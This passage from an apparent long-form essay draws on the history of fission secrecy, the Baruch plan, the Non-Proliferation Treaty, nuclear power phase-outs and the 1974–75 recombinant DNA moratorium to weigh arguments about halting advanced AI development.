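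This looks much like a stag hunt that failed because one side misjudged the other. Weart thinks the scheme came "within an inch of success" and the French might have believed a letter from Fermi or Bohr. That is encouraging for people who want AI laboratories to agree on a halt. But success would probably have gained months rather than years. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, and Rotblat noticed the extra neutrons too.

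Secrecy worked better in 1940. That June, as the French army was collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to American journals and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists decided which papers to hold back, and within weeks it fully controlled what American journals printed on fission. The official history of 1945, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary. Breit promised that authors would eventually get credit, and APS News (2024) reports that by 1946 the army itself wanted to release much of the withheld research.

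How much the secrecy achieved is less clear. Fermi had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it was very few, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down and makes them more likely to split uranium. He reluctantly kept the measurement secret. German physicists rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of, and Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements and concluded that the German graphite was unsuitable. It had more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite in Fermi's experiments, because the Americans could make theirs from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Knowing Fermi's measurement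 would not have made the German graphite suitable, but it might have persuaded the Germans to look for purer graphite.

Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper on what turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. By Ord's account, German physicists had the same idea about two months after the Americans, so secrecy did little to hinder them. The Soviets learned of plutonium's value only in 1943, from spies. Katja Grace studied the whole campaign for MIRI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

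Frightened scientists can therefore agree to stop publishing, at least temporarily and during a war. But the research continued, and Szilard himself, who had alerted President Roosevelt with Einstein, wanted the United States to do more of it.

### Why work continued after Germany's defeat

The American bomb project started largely from fear of a German one, yet Rotblat was almost alone in leaving when that fear went away. Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British spied on the German programme. The Americans made no great effort to find out how far it had got until after the Normandy landings of June 1944, and for most of the race they did not know whether they had a serious competitor.

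By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Manhattan Project had spent most of its money and was ten weeks from the first test. It cost $1.83 billion, about half of it spent in 1944, and roughly two thirds went on building plants rather than running them. Stopping would have saved little, and American leaders now wanted the bomb to end the war with Japan without an invasion. Some also wanted to finish before the Soviet Union could claim a share in occupying Japan, and to impress Stalin in negotiations over Europe. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

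The protests in the summer of 1945 opposed using the bomb, not building it. Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to drop it on Japan without first telling the Japanese the full surrender terms and giving them a chance to accept. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

This episode counts against the expectation that a race will end when the original reason for it does. Opponents of a halt can cite it as evidence that governments will always find another rival, but supporters can equally cite it as a reason to stop early, before the investment is made and the product is nearly ready. If a company or country says it is racing only because of a particular competitor, the episode also suggests asking whether it has decided what to do if that competitor drops out, and whether anyone is checking.

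### The plan for an international agency

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government was working on a plan to give them up. Consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote most of the plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough, since a government could run dangerous plants for peaceful purposes and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. They proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the scheme collapsed.

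The plan would have let nuclear research continue, even on weapons, because the agency was to study both peaceful and warlike uses. In the terms of the AI debate, national governments would have relinquished this research to a single international project. Carlsmith worries that a strict halt might leave one project in control of advanced AI, and the same worry would apply to an agency like this.

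Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed largely to please Congress and conservatives, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He called it a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The original report had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch had made the plan much tougher. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, which might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would first have to submit to a survey of its resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

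Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, so the Americans would disarm first. Each country would punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was the order of the steps, since Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, secrecy about their research and secrecy about their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Another was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet defences. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb anyway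 and expected their monopoly to last for many years, while Stalin wanted his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on fairness. In their view, the Soviets rejected the plan because it looked to them like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, they argue, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else.

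The two explanations differ mainly over whether a fairer offer could have worked in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe have better evidence on this. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, although historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking. But Boudreaux and colleagues explain why the same two governments could agree in 1968, and Zaidi and Dafoe also list equal military power among the changes that might have saved the earlier plan. If this is right, it will be very hard to persuade other countries to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

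Supporters of a halt can say that the United States officially offered to surrender the most powerful weapon in history while it was the only country that had it, an idea that would normally have seemed hopelessly naive. Opponents can answer that the offer failed even though everyone had seen the danger at Hiroshima. The opponents' argument is stronger, because Baruch's terms let the United States withdraw after the first stage with little loss, and both it and the Soviet Union kept working on bombs throughout the talks. Still, this was a single negotiation, with Stalin on one side and the Cold War beginning, so it doesn't show how often such plans would fail.

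Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about the plan and AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. Later nuclear history supports this, partly for physical reasons.

### Fissile material as a chokepoint

A bomb needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope useful for a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers have to separate the two using their difference in mass, which is just over 1 percent. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent, which contained about as much uranium-235 as 7 tonnes of natural uranium.

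By Ord's figures, the Oak Ridge site, where most of this separation took place, accounted for about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent. Plutonium is easier to purify, but it must be made in a reactor and then extracted from dangerously radioactive fuel. The bomb designs proved hard to protect. Soviet spies sent home perhaps 10,000 pages, which probably saved their country one to two years, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own enrichment plants.

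A scarce ingredient is not always a good chokepoint. At the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. General Groves thought this would hold the Soviets back, but they tested a bomb in August 1949, because lower-grade ore is too common for anyone to control. Enrichment has also become easier. Soon after the war, small teams used existing engineering techniques to build working centrifuges, which are about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods. Better algorithms and hardware may similarly weaken controls on AI chips.

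The other weakness is that enrichment is dual use. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)],

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, making a kilogram of uranium at 90 percent, which is good bomb material, takes about 193 units. About 147 of these, or three quarters, go into reaching 4.5 percent, a normal level for reactor fuel. Getting to 60 percent completes about 98 percent of the work. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms at roughly that level. A country can therefore do most of the work towards a bomb in a plant that it describes as civilian, and controls on fissile material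 need inspectors as well as scarcity.

### Test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The superpowers moved their tests underground and went on designing weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear test explosions, but it has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025. This pause in testing is about the closest that countries have come to a lasting halt in nuclear weapons research, and it covers only one kind of experiment. Established nuclear powers can still use computer simulations and data from old tests. A simple uranium bomb may not need a test at all, since the United States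 dropped one on Hiroshima without first testing the design in a nuclear explosion.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has done more. It recognises five nuclear states, and every other member promises not to acquire the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this by accounting for fissile material. Inspectors take what a plant had at the start, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. In a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, a 1 percent measurement error therefore equals a bomb's worth, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and the IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

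Several countries have abandoned nuclear weapons programmes. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure, and Libya did so in 2003. South Africa dismantled finished bombs. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts it as an unequivocal success that only ten countries have made or acquired nuclear weapons when dozens could.

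These countries are the best counterexamples to the claim that everyone who can build a powerful technology will. But South Korea could give up the bomb more easily because its ally the United States had one, as could American allies in Europe and Japan. The treaty worked partly because it did not apply equally to every country. Under a worldwide halt to superintelligence, no country could rely on an ally's superintelligence for protection, though none would need to if the halt held.

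### Kennedy's forecast and the nine nuclear states

Vermeer presents President Kennedy as predicting that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Kennedy said only that they "may", and he was speaking about a possible test ban at a news conference on 21 March 1963. Realtime1960s, a website that retells the news of the time, summarises his forecast as 10 nuclear nations by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 if there was no agreement. He was therefore warning about what might happen without a treaty. The superpowers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August, so the smaller number of nuclear nations that followed does not prove him wrong.

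By 1975 there were six or seven nuclear states, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. Today there are nine.

| Country | First test or weapon | Position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China | 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960, 1964 | Recognised as nuclear states |
| Israel (undeclared) | Late 1960s | Never joined |
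| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Around 1980 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs |
| Pakistan | 1980s, tested in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Five countries got the bomb in the first 19 years, five more in the next 42, and none in the 20 years since, although the necessary industry has become far more common. It is hard to know how much of this slowdown is due to the treaty. Many members may never have wanted a bomb, and the countries that wanted one most could stay out or leave. Early efforts to share peaceful technology also helped some countries towards weapons, as Vermeer acknowledges. But some member states did run secret programmes, and inspections, export controls and pressure from allies made those programmes slower and riskier. The treaty is probably responsible for a fair share of the slowdown.

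The shock of Hiroshima is not a sufficient explanation either. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty did not open for signature until 23 years after the bombings, which should discourage anyone who hopes that a first AI disaster will quickly produce a halt.

The slower spread of nuclear weapons supports the case for a halt meant to buy time. But for people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear the very first superintelligence, the relevant event is the first bomb, which was built six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Every success in controlling nuclear weapons came after that. However, no government tried to prevent the first bomb. A few refugee physicists tried to slow its development by letter and telegram, and their failure is weak evidence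 about what a determined group of governments could do.

Nuclear agreements between the superpowers have been less durable than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Later treaties helped bring the world total down from about 70,000 in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of those treaties are gone. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic has cited as a loose model for slowing AI, ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had already used. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no expiry date because its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. A fixed-term AI moratorium would, like New START, depend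 on relations between the rivals when it expired.

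## Nuclear power and the countries that gave it up

Several countries have given up nuclear power, some largely out of fear. Germany had 17 working power reactors in 2010 and now has none. Supporters of a halt to AI research can cite this as proof that a rich country can hold back a valuable technology. Opponents can answer that engineers and regulators made reactors acceptably safe, and that closing them was a mistake that caused deaths.

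### How regulators keep reactors safe

In most countries a company needs a licence to run a power reactor, and must persuade the regulator that the plant is safe before loading any fuel. In the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the design, the site and the emergency plans, inspects the work, and can order a plant to shut down. Some researchers want the same rule for AI. Hatz describes a proposal by Wasil and colleagues for "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds fixed in advance. People who say that humanity managed nuclear power without stopping it are therefore praising a system that forbids every new reactor until someone shows it is safe.

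Engineers also assume that any single safeguard may fail, so they build several. In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, and a concrete building surrounds the vessel. Separate systems stop the chain reaction, pump in cooling water and supply electricity if the grid fails. The fuel still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because it keeps giving off enough heat to melt.

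Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often all these layers would fail together. One main tool is the fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. When an accident requires several failures, engineers multiply their probabilities. When any one of several routes is enough, they add the routes' probabilities, which is accurate as long as those probabilities are small.

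Here is an example with invented numbers. A reactor loses its grid connection once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the crew will not restore power before the batteries run out. The fuel then melts this often per year:

0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000016.

That is once in 625,000 years. Suppose the fuel can also melt because a large pipe breaks (once in 10,000 years) and the emergency pumps fail (one time in 100). This adds 0.000001 to the yearly probability, for a total of 0.0000026, or about once in 385,000 years.

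The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 500 chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both. The chance of losing both then rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0024, and a meltdown by this route becomes six times as likely. A third generator would cut the risk fiftyfold if failures were independent, but by only about a sixth if the same flood could disable all three. Something like this happened at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators.

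The first large assessment of this kind, an American government study of 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), the world's power reactors had run for a total of 20,163 years by the end of 2024. In that time the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, wrecked five cores, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only American designs and three of the five cores were at one plant. Still, its estimate would have been much too low for the world as a whole. Fault trees are probably more reliable for finding a plant's weakest point than for predicting how often it will melt down.

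### What the accidents did to construction

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, but released little radiation. On 26 April 1986, explosions tore open a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the fire spread radioactive material across Europe for about nine days. More than 500,000 people worked on the emergency response and the later clean-up.

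Russell argues that these accidents and Fukushima severely curtailed the industry. He points out that the world added capacity about a tenth as fast between 1991 and 2010 as just before Chernobyl. IAEA figures support his comparison, with net capacity growing by about 26 gigawatts (GW) a year from 1983 to 1985 and by 2.6 GW a year from 1991 to 2010. (A large reactor supplies about 1 GW.) But reactors take years to build, so most of those that came online in the early 1980s resulted from decisions made in the 1970s. Construction starts are a better guide to when companies and governments lost interest.

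| Period | Construction starts per year | Capacity at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | 39.7 | 84 GW |
| 1977–78 | 23.0 | 112 GW |
| 1979–85 | 18.4 | 246 GW |
| 1986–90 | 7.8 | 318 GW |
| 1991–95 | 2.2 | 341 GW |

Construction starts on nuclear reactors had fallen by about 40 percent before the Three Mile Island accident. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years, and reactors cost more than buyers had expected. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s.

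Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had one. Depending on the calculation, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year after the accident, and the drop was much larger in democracies. These figures probably overstate the accident's effect, because builders had to start a reactor around 1980 for it to come online in the late 1980s, and they were already starting far fewer by then.

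Their evidence on politics is more persuasive. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, members of the US Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they had received more money from fossil-fuel companies. Makarin and colleagues find no such pattern before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. Chernobyl seems to have given the industry's existing opponents a better argument.

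Regulation also raised costs, especially when regulators changed their requirements after construction began. Companies around the world have abandoned about 90 half-built reactors since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. Makarin and colleagues report that the estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese plants took four to six years and about $2 billion per reactor. But regulation and accidents are hard to separate as causes, because regulators wrote many of the new rules in response to the accidents.

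Cheap gas can't explain a collapse that began in the 1970s, because the American shale boom lowered gas prices only from about 2008. Those lower prices did help to close some old reactors, and they discouraged companies from building new ones, since a gas plant takes only about two years to build.

Fukushima had a large effect on nuclear power in a few countries. The world's operating nuclear capacity fell from 371 GW in 2010 to 361 GW in 2015. Japan and Germany together lost 34 GW over those years, so the rest of the world must have gained about 24 GW.

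### Italy, Germany and the revival

Italy had only four power reactors, with a combined capacity of 1.4 GW. In a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, Italians voted against measures that supported nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 1990. A later government planned to build new ones, but about 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Italy replaced nuclear power largely with gas and imported electricity, some of it from French reactors.

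Germany gave up much more, since nuclear power supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity. People had been protesting against it since the 1970s. Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, which took power in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a phase-out. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the existing plants into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident, an estimated 250,000 people joined protests across Germany. Merkel took eight older reactors offline almost immediately, and by May 2011 her government had decided to close all 17 by the end of 2022. The last three ran until 15 April 2023.

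RenewEconomy, an Australian news site, counts five places that have ended their nuclear power programmes: Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and Taiwan, which closed its last reactor in 2025. Lithuania closed its two Chernobyl-type reactors because the European Union made this a condition of joining, so domestic fear of accidents was not always the main reason.

Germany also kept much of the science and industry behind nuclear power. *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), an overview by the country's reactor safety organisation, GRS, lists six research reactors, a fuel factory and a uranium enrichment plant still running there. The phase-out is therefore a precedent for banning the use of a technology, but a much weaker one for stopping research into it.

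Elsewhere nuclear power is growing again. Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.) The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* counts 78 gigawatts of reactor capacity under construction in 15 countries. Half of it is in China, which also had nine of the ten construction starts in 2025. Belgium lifted its ban on new reactors in May 2025. In the United States, there are plans to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft.

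The revival is modest by the industry's past standards. Nuclear power's share of world electricity is about 9 percent, down from 17.5 percent in 1996. pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reports 104 reactor start-ups and 101 closures over two decades. China had 51 of the start-ups and none of the closures, so the rest of the world closed almost twice as many reactors as it opened.

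### What Germany's phase-out cost

Whether it was wise to close reactors depends heavily on what replaced them. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that generating a terawatt-hour of electricity in Europe causes about 33 deaths with lignite (brown coal), 25 with hard coal, 18 with oil, 3 with gas and less than 0.1 with nuclear power. Nearly all of the fossil fuel deaths come from air pollution.

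A severe accident does not change this order. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s. If Chernobyl eventually causes 60,000 deaths, one of the higher estimates, that adds 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour. Nuclear power would still be about 40 times safer than hard coal.

In the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha applied this kind of reasoning to Germany. They could observe what power plants did after 2011, but not what the plants would have done if the reactors had stayed open. So they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions. They estimated the effect of the phase-out as the difference between the model's predictions with and without the closures.

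In this draft, which covered the years to 2017, Germany lost about 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Plants burning hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports supplied about 10 TWh. The extra pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year. That is about 26 deaths for each of the roughly 43 terawatt-hours that German fossil-fuel plants added, very close to the *Lancet* figure for hard coal. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths. They valued the reduced risk of accidents and the savings on nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion on very pessimistic assumptions.

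The total depends heavily on the value placed on a life, and falls to $6.4 billion if that value is cut from $7.9 million to $3 million. The final version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, published in 2022, gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year but has the same main conclusion. Campaigners have published higher death tolls. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year.

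Could fear of a rare disaster still justify the closures? The working paper includes a simple test. Closing the reactors about ten years early would cost roughly $250 billion in total, and an accident like Fukushima might cost $750 billion. The closures therefore pay for themselves only if the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was at least

250 / 750 = 1/3.

The draft cites an estimate of a 50 percent chance of an accident at least that large somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years was about 1 percent at most. Even at the low end of the published costs, closing the reactors would break even only if the risk were nearly 10 percent. If coal replaces the reactors, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that closing them was a net loss. The case for that conclusion would have been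 much weaker if Germany had closed its coal plants first and its reactors last.

Most Germans disagreed with this verdict or never heard it. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people remember the fear after Chernobyl but cannot trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular power plant.

### What the precedent suggests about AI

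The record of nuclear power is good evidence that regulation can make a dangerous technology tolerable. Per unit of electricity, it has killed far fewer people than coal, accidents included. But regulators learned partly from those accidents. After Chernobyl, engineers studied and modified every reactor of the same type, and governments tightened their standards. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone would get to learn from the first disaster. Regulators of AI would also lack the failure rates that go into a fault tree. Engineers have started diesel generators many thousands of times and know how often they fail, but nobody knows how often a frontier model will pursue the wrong aim. And if a company uses copies of one model to monitor each other, the copies share the same faults and can all fail together, just as one flood can disable three generators in the same basement.

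AI Impacts, a research group, thinks ordinary institutions could bring about a pause in AI of about fifty years. It points out that regulation made new American reactors uneconomical for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing, and that enforcement did not require a police state. This is a fair answer to people who say that a useful technology can never be held back. It is less convincing as a forecast about AI, because by the 1980s many reactors were poor investments even without public opposition, and investors who had lost billions on half-built plants needed little persuading to stop. AI companies, by contrast, are raising enormous sums to expand.

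Rich countries also had other ways to make electricity. Germany had coal, Italy could import electricity from its neighbours, and neither lost a war or an industry by giving up reactors. France, which has little coal or gas of its own, still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. A government that believed AI had no substitute would be more likely to keep developing it, as France kept its reactors.

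The long pause in building reactors slowed innovation. AI Impacts notes that countries building them today still use designs from before 1970. But what researchers had already learned survived the pause. China now runs an experimental molten-salt reactor based on one that operated at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969, and a power plant based on a German reactor that closed in 1988. An AI halt that left papers and code in circulation would similarly leave a starting point for whoever resumed the work.

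The German death toll is the best evidence that opponents of a halt have, since it shows that caution can cause deaths that nobody notices. Makarin and colleagues add that countries that stopped building reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and old reactors have more accidents. A halt to new AI models could likewise leave people relying for years on existing models with known flaws. But the same calculation that counts against the phase-out can favour a halt if the possible disaster is large enough. With a loss 100 times that of Fukushima, the break-even chance in the German calculation falls from 33 percent to 0.33 percent, and people who take the risk of extinction seriously are considering a far larger loss.

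Russell uses nuclear power to argue that progress depends on safety, because an industry that neglects its risks ends up losing its benefits. Some AI researchers accuse people who warn of danger of being against AI, and he responds by asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". The construction figures weaken his argument somewhat, because the decline started before the accidents. Germany also lost most of the benefits it gave up because of how voters and politicians reacted to an accident in Japan that damaged no German reactors. Someone could conclude from this that AI companies should worry more about public panic than about safety.

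Yet a company can't control how the public will react, but it can work to prevent its own accidents. It has much less control over accidents at other companies. The reactor at Chernobyl was a Soviet design that Western countries did not use for their power plants, and the disaster still hurt the nuclear industry in those countries. A careful AI developer therefore has a selfish reason to want strict rules for its careless competitors, at least for accidents that the industry and the public would survive.

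## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain genetic experiments. Seven months later they agreed to resume most of them under rules they had largely written themselves.

### What the biologists feared

To combine DNA from different sources, researchers often start with plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria have in addition to their main chromosome. A researcher cuts open a plasmid with an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence, then uses the same enzyme to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. The cut ends fit each other, so some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The result is still a bacterium. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health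 Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the addition is usually one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands.

The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene, an antibiotic resistance gene or tumour virus DNA might infect someone and pass its plasmid to other gut bacteria. The British biologist Sydney Brenner warned that accidents in this field, unlike car accidents, "are self-replicating and could also be contagious". Joy made the same point about several technologies 25 years later.

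Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed one such experiment. In 1971 his group was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into *E. coli*, which grows in the human gut. Pollack later called the situation "a pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues and put off the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. Millions of people had received SV40 by accident in polio vaccine during the 1950s, apparently without harm, but nobody knew what its genes would do inside gut bacteria.

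### Which experiments stopped

In June 1973, at a Gordon Conference (an informal summer meeting for researchers), Herbert Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each with resistance to a different antibiotic. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning those still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, told the academy that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a committee. The academy asked Berg to lead it.

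The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

1. Making new plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin gene or a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature.
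2. Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that copies itself.

Berg's committee asked scientists to weigh plans for joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids carefully, but not to stop such work. The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

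According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Some researchers gave up work they had already begun. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama circulated a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own experiments of the first type. But nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that members of the Soviet delegation to the 1975 meeting were involved in it. The claim that everyone complied is therefore fairly reliable for open science but nearly worthless for secret military laboratories.

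### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They found it much harder to agree on rules than on the need for a pause. When one panel proposed detailed restrictions on work with plasmids, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had handled the organisms that cause them. The members admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, the codiscoverer of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the panel's restrictions.

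On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident. One of them suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the research. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish the job themselves, and Cobb likewise concludes that they accepted rules because they feared the government would impose harsher ones.

On the last morning Brenner proposed a test vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and an overwhelming majority agreed. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' full statement. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the full statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States.

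*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle behind the agreement. The measures used to keep organisms from escaping, known as containment, were to match the estimated risk of each experiment. The rules were to begin strict and change as people learned more. A few experiments would stay off limits, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

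### How the 1976 guidelines worked

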